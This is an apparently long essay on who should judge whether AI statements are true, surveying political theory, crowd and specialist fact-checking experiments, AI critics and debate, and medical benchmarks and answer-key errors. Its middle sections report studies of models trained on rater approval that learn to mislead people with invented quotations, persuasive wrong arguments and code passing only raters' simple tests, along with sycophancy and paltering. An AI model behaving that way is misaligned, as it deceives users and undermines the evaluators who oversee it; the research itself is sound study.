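Companies looking for "community representatives" often confuse two of the meanings of representation that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). A representative may resemble a group, as a good sample resembles a population, or act for it, as a lawyer acts for a client. Pitkin pointed out that we can hold people to account for their actions, but hardly for their characteristics. A woman on a panel can resemble other women in many ways without having any duty to explain her vote to them.

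Jane Mansbridge, also a political theorist, argued in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999) that resemblance can still be valuable under some conditions. She thought it helps most where a group has good reason to distrust outsiders, or where its interests on an issue are still unformed, so that a representative has to rely on shared experience when something unexpected comes up. Both conditions seem likely to hold for some chatbot users. Few communities, for example, have a settled position on how a model should express uncertainty. But Mansbridge also warned against assuming that all members of a group share some essential outlook, and against scrutinizing a representative less because of a shared background.

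Suppose an AI company invites the director of a disability charity to advise it on medical answers. The company chose her and can stop inviting her. If the charity has members who elect its board, some disabled people have a say in whether she stays. If not, she may be well informed and sincere, but the people she speaks for can't appoint or dismiss her. The company should at least find out who selected her, whether she reports back to anyone, and who could replace her if they disliked what she agreed to.

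A panel chosen by lot avoids some of these problems, since nobody handpicks its members. The French climate convention selected people to match the population on six characteristics, including age, education and type of area. The members had no constituents, but Ter-Minassian reports that media attention pressured them to act as public representatives as well as deliberators. Some members also felt that the experts were steering the discussion. Such a panel can show what a varied group of citizens thinks after some study, but it has no mandate to accept a compromise on everyone else's behalf.

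Whether someone needs a mandate to speak for others depends on what they are doing. A Spanish speaker can report that a chatbot gave the wrong deadline without a mandate, because anyone can check the deadline. She would need one to agree, on behalf of all Spanish speakers, that the company may leave the Spanish answers less accurate until next year.

### Why knowing better does not confer authority

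Even if the product manager finds the right expert, it doesn't follow that the expert should decide what the chatbot does. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund grants that some citizens are more competent than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. A neighbour who knows a lot about nutrition may be right about your diet, but you don't have to obey him. For Estlund, political authority needs a justification that everyone with a reasonable point of view could accept, and no choice of experts would meet that standard.

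Arizona's deadline for fixing a ballot signature is the same whoever announces it. Estlund could accept this, because stating a fact is not ruling over anyone. In an AI company, though, a factual finding usually comes with a decision. Somebody has to choose whether the chatbot should state the deadline, link to the county's website or refuse to answer, and each choice helps some voters and inconveniences others. Collins and Evans make a similar distinction. They argue that specialists have rights in the technical part of a decision because of what they know, while everyone affected has political rights as a citizen or stakeholder.

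Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a pandemic lockdown would prevent. Whether that was worth closing the schools was partly a question about what people value, and epidemiologists have no special knowledge of that. Lockdowns are therefore a poor example of what Ter-Minassian uses them to show, that epidemiological expertise "necessarily superseded public opinion".

Estlund's objection also applies to the developers. They have no public mandate either, and they aren't the experts on most of the subjects their models cover.

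### What ethicists know

Several parts of truthfulness involve ethical choices. If someone with advanced cancer asks a chatbot how a new treatment works, the chatbot could explain it accurately without mentioning that most patients live for less than a year. An oncologist can confirm the figure, but her training doesn't settle whether the chatbot should volunteer it. Similarly, an election official knows that Utah accepts a voter's signature in place of an identification number, but that knowledge doesn't settle whether leaving this out is deceptive or just brief.

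Evans and colleagues discuss other cases in which a falsehood might do some good, such as a white lie about whether a haircut looks nice, or a counsellor's lie to stop a patient with impaired judgment from doing harm. A caveat can make fiction truthful, but it would defeat the purpose of a white lie. Evans and colleagues suggest that a truthful system could decline to comment instead. It would have to do so consistently, because if a chatbot praised good haircuts and fell silent only about bad ones, users could tell what its silence meant. They would also consider tightly controlled exceptions, such as letting the police use an untruthful system undercover with a court order.

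They propose to penalise overconfidence on contested claims. The penalty would apply to a flat statement that a high minimum wage has no effect on employment, but not to a statement that the effect seems small in most places and that many people disagree. Even a statement that the Earth seems flat would be acceptable if it added that almost every scientist thinks otherwise. This leaves some room for dissenting views, but somebody has to decide how much hedging is enough, and a user who skims past the hedge could still be misinformed.

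Philosophers disagree about whether ethicists are better than other people at making these decisions. Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that they can be, because someone who understands moral concepts, knows the arguments and has time to gather facts and think should reach sound conclusions more often than someone who does not. David Archard disagreed in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011). He argued that philosophers base their theories on common-sense morality and test them against it, and that ordinary people know this morality just as well.

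Goldman's kinds of evidence support Archard's case against deferring to an ethicist's verdict. No observable event, such as a predicted eclipse, can show that an ethicist was right about white lies, so there are no track records to consult. Ethicists also disagree too much for a headcount to help. But the manager who couldn't follow the lawyers can follow much of an argument about deception, because its premises are mostly about things she understands. Singer may well be right that training makes people better at constructing such arguments. Ethicists can therefore be useful advisers if they explain their reasons and let other people assess them, but they have a much weaker claim to a casting vote.

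### Bodies that judge AI statements

Evans and colleagues have the most detailed plan for turning these roles into institutions. They propose bodies that would certify AI systems before release and rule on statements that people challenge afterwards.

An adjudicator would first work out what the statement claims, giving more weight to the interpretations listeners are more likely to adopt. It would then apply the test for negligent falsehoods. Evidence that emerged after the statement can show that it was false, but not that the system was negligent. One way to judge negligence is to see what similar systems say in the same situation. This comparison is weak when the systems make similar errors. Most of the tested models gave the old rule for Arizona's signature deadline, so almost any of them would pass. Evans and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest that evaluators could build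 their own AI systems for comparison.

Certification and adjudication have different weaknesses. If a system states one negligent falsehood per thousand inputs, a certifier needs thousands of test inputs to estimate the rate, and test conversations may not resemble real ones. Adjudicators judge real conversations, but only after a false statement has reached a user.

Most challenges would go to inexpensive, largely automated checks. For the few that need a full investigation, Evans and colleagues suggest panels of subject-matter experts, or juries of randomly chosen people given enough time to learn about the issue. The automated checks would be designed to predict what a full investigation would conclude, so a few careful human judgments could shape a very large number of routine ones, and any errors in those judgments would be repeated across them.

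Human oversight of AI accuracy assumes that evaluators understand a subject at least as well as the system they are judging. If they don't, they must either penalise claims they can't verify or take them on trust. In 2021 Evans and colleagues thought a group of human experts could still outperform AI on almost all questions, but they expected that to change. Evaluators would then need help from AI systems they already trusted, or would have to certify how a system was trained instead of checking what it says.

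The political capture that Evans and colleagues fear could have lasting effects. A government could appoint sympathetic judges whose rulings outlast it, either as precedents or because later evaluators rely on AI systems that the captured body approved. Certifiers might demand "brainwashed" systems, and controls on AI speech might spread to human speech. Evans and colleagues would consider it a warning sign if a rule forbade AI systems from expressing an opinion, however carefully hedged. They also suggest having several evaluation bodies, so that no single one controls what counts as true, though they concede that this gives interest groups more bodies to capture. Decentralised systems modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets might be harder to take over.

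Letting systems say almost anything with a caveat is a good defence against outright bans, but a weaker one against a body that labels inconvenient facts as contested. Evans and colleagues mention "Smoking causes cancer" as a statement that powerful interests would have found unwelcome in the 1950s. A captured adjudicator could have served the tobacco companies very well without calling the statement false, by requiring every chatbot to add that experts disagreed.

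Later work has addressed who should define the truth that a system must tell. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) found that European law imposes only limited, sector-specific duties of this kind. They argue that developers should have a legal duty to align their models with truth through open, democratic processes. Openness would make it easier to notice if an interest group captured the process, but the organisers would still have to decide which questions to put to the public and which to refer to an official source, such as a county election office.

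## Experiments: can lay people and specialists tell when a model is wrong?

An organiser choosing between asking a crowd and asking a county election office needs to know how often each is right. Experimenters can measure this using questions whose answers they have already established by other means. The best-known comparisons of crowds with professionals used news articles written by people, before chatbots were in wide use.

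### Crowds against fact-checkers

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) selected 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged as likely to need checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article online, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers also hired 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, spending about 36 seconds on each. The researchers then averaged the ratings within small groups that had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

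The fact-checkers often disagreed. All three gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles, and each gave a different verdict on 8.7%. Their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. The average scores of eight lay raters who could see the publisher's web address had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than the correlation among fact-checkers. With 22 lay raters, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher.

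This comparison is a little generous to the crowd. Averaging three fact-checkers' scores cancels some of their individual errors, so it is easier to agree with the average than with any one of them. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the others as well as they agreed among themselves, her scores would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. By that standard, the 22 lay raters did almost as well as a professional.

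Individual raters were much less reliable than the crowd, and Allen and colleagues warn that they often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well. Using only raters with above-average political knowledge didn't significantly improve a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the agreement among fact-checkers.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got a less favourable result in *Moderating with the Mob*. They sent 135 popular stories to fact-checkers and ordinary Americans, and collected all the verdicts within 72 hours of publication. *A Modest Ox*, by team members Sanderson and Tucker (2021), gives the main figures. A single fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds stayed below 63% when the team combined their votes by simple rules, or reached 64% if they included only people with high political knowledge.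 The best machine-learning methods for combining the votes reached 68%, compared with a professional benchmark of 69.4% for the same articles.

Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons for the difference. Their stories all came from low-quality sites known to publish false news, whereas the Facebook set also included mainstream outlets. Their stories were new, while many of Facebook's were months or years old, and whether they were true was already well established. Their raters also received the whole article, not just the top. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, but the first two fit the theory of juries. A site that invents stories supplies misleading evidence that extra judges can't correct, and in the first three days there may be no published correction to counter it.

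Chatbot answers are more like these new stories than the older ones. Usually nobody has checked an answer before the user reads it, and there is no familiar publisher's name to serve as a clue.

### Training a model on the approval of hurried raters

Human feedback training adds a further difficulty, because the model adapts to whatever its raters approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes a model better at being right or only better at seeming right. ("RLHF" is the usual abbreviation for this kind of training.)

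The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. For each task, the researchers trained a small model, with about seven billion parameters, to earn higher scores from an automatic stand-in for human raters. They tried two stand-ins for the reading task, one that imitated people's ratings of similar answers and arguments, and one that imitated the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the score depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests of their own.

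People then judged the models' answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and stand-in for raters | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
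|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first row, raters went from being right more than half the time to being right 41.5% of the time. Under Condorcet's theorem, when accuracy is below 50%, adding raters makes a majority vote less accurate. Raters put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on programs from the trained model.

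The raters' comments and the answers suggest that, after training, the model's arguments were consistent and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which was easy to spot. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters relied on their own simple tests. One program passed every test that the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

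Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious faults in the training. The software had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that some 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic scorer was not given the passage. The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer and the scorer couldn't recognise it, so both could only work on how an argument sounded.

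When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only the reading task with general preferences, and not the part with human raters. They found a milder version of the same fault in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to follow.

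The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people, but they are better evidence of how well raters catch errors. Whatever made the trained model persuasive, raters who had the passage approved about two-thirds of its wrong answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about fifteen minutes to read, and the raters had three minutes. A developer who gives its raters similar deadlines should expect them to judge an answer mainly by the argument given for it.

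*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers further evidence that models can become less candid as satisfaction with their answers rises. It measured four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. After human feedback training, the share of answers that received the top rating from evaluators rose by 48%, to more than 80%. All four kinds of misleading language also became more common in a test set about marketplace advice.

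Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in released products trained on their users' reactions (the best-known case is the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025). But they doubt that it happens as much when a developer trains on paid annotators' ratings.

### Agreement and correction

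Even unhurried raters would push models towards sycophancy if they disliked being told they were wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's misconception to a correct one. As Wen and colleagues point out, the model in the study with people had instructions to deceive them. The result shows that raters can fall for such answers, but it is weaker evidence of how often an ordinary model writes them.

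Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people on personal conflicts. Sycophantic answers made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet people rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its model on those ratings would make the problem worse, even if every sentence in the answers were true.

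More recent models often correct their users, but the users may not notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on requests that contained a false statement. For example, a student might ask for search terms to study a supposed fact that was false. Across five languages, 65.3% of the answers to requests like this objected to the statement in some way, but many objections were indirect, and models often mixed them with praise or agreement.

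The researchers then showed such answers to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated the accuracy of each statement before and after reading. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably made people's beliefs more accurate. Even then, English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. After an indirect objection, both figures were below 29%. Chinese speakers' ratings improved significantly only after answers that first agreed and then objected indirectly.

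The answers averaged nearly 47 lines, and two or three of those contained the objection. The participants were also busy picking out search terms, as a real student would be, and had little reason to look for a correction. The experiment therefore measures what people notice in passing, not what they could find if asked to check. Noticing in passing is probably closer to how end users read in daily life. Because readers can miss a correction, a specialist who checks only whether an answer contains the right fact may pass an answer that leaves most of its readers misinformed.

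### Specialists and lay people on the same questions

The classic measurement of the knowledge gap between specialists and non-specialists is a test called GPQA. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) had specialists write 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, then tested other people on them. Those who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

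The writers wanted questions that people couldn't answer with a search engine, so the gap between specialists and non-specialists is presumably wider than it would be on everyday questions. Even after discounting mistakes they later recognised, the specialists scored only 74%. Some of the remaining errors may be in the test itself, a common problem with tests written by experts. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had beaten specialists on a difficult subset of these questions, so on some subjects even a specialist may now answer less accurately than the model being judged.

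GPQA measures whether people can answer a question themselves. Judging an answer could be easier, because a reader may recognise a good explanation that they couldn't have produced. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared lay and specialist judges more directly. GPT-5.6 replied to posts by people in distress, either in its default style or in the role of a friend or a therapist. Two annotators with clinical training used a rubric to mark whether each reply did things such as comforting the person or endorsing their view of who was to blame. About three lay raters, from a pool of 94 American adults, marked each reply using a simplified version of the rubric.

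By majority vote, the lay raters identified 86% of the comforting behaviours that both specialists had marked, but only 60% of the endorsements. They rarely saw endorsement where the specialists agreed there was none. In a larger set of replies, the friend role produced more endorsement than the therapist role, but lay raters considered the two about equally helpful, so helpfulness ratings alone would have missed the difference.

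The 60% is 18 cases out of 30, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 42% and 75%. Endorsing a user's view is close to sycophancy, though it isn't the same as stating a falsehood. The experiment suggests that lay raters miss much of this endorsement even when the rubric tells them to look for it. Their scores for endorsement were almost unrelated to one another, so adding a few more raters might help if their errors are mostly random.

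In a smaller comparison, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) asked ten lay people and five physicians to rate models' answers to medical questions phrased as a patient might ask them. The lay people rated every model favourably and hardly distinguished between them. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered those answers more accurate and complete. For Gemini, lay people's trust rose with physicians' ratings of accuracy. With so few raters, neither pattern is firm, but the first suggests that a model trained to please lay readers could lose details that a physician would want to keep.

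Studies like these need real specialists, and asking people whether they are experts is a poor way to find them. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Self-declared experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, and the other crowdworkers 69.0%. Local students with language training scored 80.8%. The study's explanation is that the recruitment site hadn't made clear that "expertise" meant training in linguistics.

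Real specialists can also be careless. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) reports on ten experts who tested a system that answered questions about research papers. They devised shrewd questions, and most preferred the system to admit it didn't know rather than attempt an unreliable answer. But only one set out to check whether the system's citations were correct. The others came across the false ones by accident. A careful lay rater with a checklist might do better at this kind of routine task.

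### Searching, AI critics and debate

GPQA suggests that a search engine does little for raters who lack the background to use what they find. Searching can also mislead people. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people who searched for information about a false news story became more likely to believe it. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sites. An organiser could reduce this risk by giving raters the official page and asking whether the answer agrees with it.

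AI critics are models that point out possible faults in another model's answer. McAleese and colleagues trained one at OpenAI to review code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It found many bugs, including errors in training data that human raters had called flawless, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

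People and models also overlook different things. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how well a human expert and several models spotted errors in how cancer studies presented their results, though the sample was very small. The expert found four errors, and the models found only one of these, a miscalculated percentage. GPT-5 found three that the expert missed. Two models also reported errors that they had invented or distorted. The models' reviews overlapped with one another far more than with the expert's, so adding a second model would probably have helped less than adding a person.

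A critic helps people only if they can tell its good advice from its bad. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rating teaching videos saw an AI judge's verdicts, some with planted errors. Given one correct verdict and one planted error, the experts agreed less with the error 77% of the time. However, they rarely changed their own ratings, which protected them from the planted errors but must also have limited what they could gain from the correct verdicts.

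In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and try to expose each other's mistakes, so the judge only has to decide which model has the better case. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about long passages that the debaters could read and quote but the judges could not see. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion by AI, reports that human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Letting the judges question the debaters made little difference.

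Khan and colleagues also tested a single adviser, which argued for one answer unopposed. More persuasive debaters made language-model judges more accurate, but a more persuasive lone adviser made them less accurate. Persuasive skill helped an adviser most when it was defending the wrong answer. In an earlier experiment with human debaters, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from one adviser who was wrong half the time.

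An ordinary chatbot gives one answer and argues for it. If Khan and colleagues' result carries over to people, a more eloquent chatbot could make its users less accurate whenever it is wrong. A second model arguing the opposite side might help. On the Pennsylvania ballot question, it could quote the appeals court's ruling, and the first model would have to explain why the ruling doesn't settle the question. But this works only if at least one of the models has found the ruling. If both had learned only the old rule, the model assigned the correct answer would have little to support it with, and the judge would probably choose the wrong answer.

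### Questions without an answer key

In most of these experiments, someone had settled the answer in advance. For the reading questions, three to five people with no time limit had agreed on the answer, and Wen and colleagues then narrowed four options to two, so one side of each debate was always right. But when a voter asks a chatbot whether mail voting is safe, neither of two opposing answers may be right, and the better answer may be that it depends on what the voter means by "safe". Learning to pick the winner of a debate gives a judge no practice in giving that kind of answer.

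The news experiments come closer to this difficulty because their answer key was itself a set of fact-checkers' opinions. Allen and colleagues discussed some disputed verdicts with their fact-checkers and found reasoned disagreements, not carelessness. Lay crowds ranked a true article above one that wasn't true at least 90% of the time when all three fact-checkers had agreed, and between 74% and 78% of the time when they had disagreed. These results don't show whether the crowds judged the disputed articles less accurately or the answer key was less reliable for them. The same doubt applies to the finding by Chi and colleagues that lay raters missed 40% of the endorsements, since the two specialists in that study agreed only moderately with each other about endorsement.

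Balancing a crowd politically partly addresses disputes over the answer key. Allen and colleagues say this works in the United States partly because the two main parties are similar in size, so neither can outvote the other. They warn that elsewhere a majority might certify falsehoods about a minority. This would not show up in an accuracy score if the same majority had written the answer key.

Debate may help people judge some contested claims that have an answer. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream and with sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims. Both groups judged more accurately after a debate between two models than after advice from one, although the sceptics gained less. The researchers could measure accuracy because they chose claims that scientific evidence had settled. They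 could not have measured it on a question such as whether schools should have closed, where they could only have recorded how many people changed their minds.

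## Tests and audits run by specialists

A patient's question about chest pain can have many good answers, so nobody can mark a chatbot's reply against a single correct one. Specialists have to decide beforehand what a good answer would contain. They do this for benchmarks, which are standard tests developers can run on every new model, and for audits, in which outsiders put questions to the products the public uses.

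### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Each of its 5,000 conversations ends with a message from a patient or clinician that the tested model must answer. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of things the answer should include or avoid. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria in all.

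A criterion is worth anything from −10 to +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote two examples. An answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. If criterion $i$ is worth $p_i$ points, and $m_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

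$$\frac{\sum_i m_i\,p_i}{\sum_{p_i>0} p_i}$$

The lower sum counts only the positive points, so a perfect answer scores 1.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from their own company's medical chatbot. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a large bleed in a joint. The patient has already had clotting factor, but the blood pressure is still dropping and the swelling is getting worse. The chatbot recommends fluids and more clotting factor.

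| Criterion | Points | Met? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for emergency help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, which becomes zero under Ravichandran and colleagues' version of the rule. If the answer had opened by telling the clinician to call the emergency team, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 68%. The physicians who wrote this rubric clearly thought calling for help mattered more than anything else in the answer.

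Other physicians might have chosen different weights. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for valuing one criterion above another, and no formal link between its criteria and the strength of the medical evidence. It proposes generating criteria automatically from clinical guidelines instead. Those criteria would be easier to trace to their source, but a guideline on haemophilia may well not cover how early in a message a chatbot should mention the emergency team.

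### How often physicians agree

Physicians can't read every answer from every new model, so OpenAI uses one of its own models, GPT-4.1, to decide which criteria an answer meets. To check this grader, OpenAI also collected verdicts from physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether a given answer met a given criterion.

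The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. That rate is low partly because they said "met" 77% of the time. Two people who said "met" that often at random would disagree on only about 35% of cases. On OpenAI's measure, which gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight, agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that which physician gave the verdict explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Removing the verdicts of seven physicians with unusual records barely changed the rate of disagreement, so differences in how strict physicians are do not seem to be its main cause.

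Physicians were more than twice as likely, in terms of odds, to disagree when the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant information. Real medical uncertainty had no such effect, possibly because physicians can agree that the evidence is unclear but each has to guess at a patient's missing details. A test writer could supply those details, but the conversations would then look less like the messages patients send. Adding them also wouldn't reduce disagreement much, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

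The automatic grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. In a sample of 3,000 graded examples, Agnoli and colleagues found that its agreement with physicians was 0.707 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.681 among physicians. But because GPT-4.1 grades every answer, its blind spots can affect all the scores, whereas blind spots vary from one physician to another. If it tends to overlook vagueness in references to emergency help, for example, every model that writes vaguely will score higher than it should.

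Agreement is no better among business experts. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, had 47 people with management experience in Europe write 413 tasks for models, each with a checklist of what a good answer needed. Two experts then graded each answer independently. Given the same two answers, they would prefer the same one only about two-thirds of the time. Written criteria seem to help only a little, as agreement rose to just over 70% when the experts went by the checklist instead of their overall preference.

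### Newer versions of the test

A benchmark is of little use once most good models score about the same. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical benchmarks, tried eight models on HealthBench and dropped it because it no longer separated them well. It kept HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI test with 525 cases based on questions from clinicians. The newer test adjusts scores for length, since a long answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion. It also includes negative scores in a model's average, whereas counting them as zero would give a dangerous answer the same score as a useless one.

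OpenAI released the HealthBench Professional test together with ChatGPT for Clinicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the company claimed that its GPT-5.4 model outscored physicians on the test even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI chose the test and was promoting the product, so independent results are more useful. *InclusionMed* ran HealthBench Professional on 22 models. The ten that ranked highest across all its benchmarks were better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. People who judge a medical chatbot by how well it explains things may therefore overestimate the quality of its advice.

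Tests of medical advice need to reflect local practice. *ClinConsensus* (2026) is a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, each with 30 physician-curated criteria. According to the paper, HealthBench does not cover China's clinical guidelines. ClinConsensus also gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of the criteria, so a model can't reach a respectable average with answers that each contain only a little good advice.

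### Mistakes in the answer key

Some specialist tests use questions with one short, correct answer, so they don't need rubrics. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 such questions in dozens of subjects, which specialists wrote to be harder than those in earlier tests. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, announced that it had checked the exam's 321 chemistry and biology questions without images.

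FutureHouse worked with independent specialists and used one of its own tools to check official answers in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, although people have made only a few atoms of it. FutureHouse pointed out that oganesson is probably a solid and that some chemists doubt whether it is noble.

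According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. The rule for accepting questions made this worse, because a question qualified only if leading models got it "wrong", and a model that answers correctly will always appear to fail if the answer key is wrong.

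An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong official answer, which the models never give, and the models correctly answer 90% of the rest. All the faulty questions pass the filter, but only 10% of the sound ones do. The share of faulty questions in the finished test is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.10}\approx 34\%$$

Anyone who builds a test out of questions that models fail should therefore check the surviving questions much more carefully than the original set. *EuroExec* used a similar filter, rewriting its questions and checklists about 30 times on average, until a model's answer no longer satisfied an automatic grader. A blind test suggests that the checklists are still reasonable, because expert-written answers met 94.9% of the requirements on a sample of 33 questions.

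*Humanity's Last Exam* reports a review that its own team ran after FutureHouse's. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% across all subjects. If one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, the 18% would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the gap between the two reviews may therefore come from how many experts have to object before a question counts as faulty.

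In *HLE-Verified* (2026), others tried to repair the test by having specialists check each question's wording, answer and explanation separately. A question could be reviewed again if several strong models all failed it, but a specialist made the final decision. The project admits a question only if there is positive evidence that it is sound. Keeping a bad question distorts the comparison between models, while leaving out a good one only makes the test smaller.

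Expert mathematicians also make mistakes when they write test problems. They wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would now check them. In June, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

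Epoch has published only twelve of the FrontierMath problems. Keeping the rest private helps stop developers from training models on the answers, but it also means few outsiders could have noticed the errors. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has exclusive access to part of it. FutureHouse could check the *Humanity's Last Exam* questions because it could read them. A benchmark's owner could keep its questions private and still catch errors by paying outside specialists to review them before anyone used the scores.

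A faulty answer key is especially harmful when models are very good. If 10% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that is always right will score 90%. A higher score would suggest that the model had learned the mistakes.

### Auditing the products that people use

Benchmarks usually test a model directly, but most people use one inside a product that adds a search tool and the company's own instructions. Specialists can reuse a benchmark's rubrics to audit such a product. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and had GPT-4.1 grade the AI Overviews, the summaries shown above the search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points, scoring higher on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%). On questions where the physicians' rubric listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of summaries contained one.

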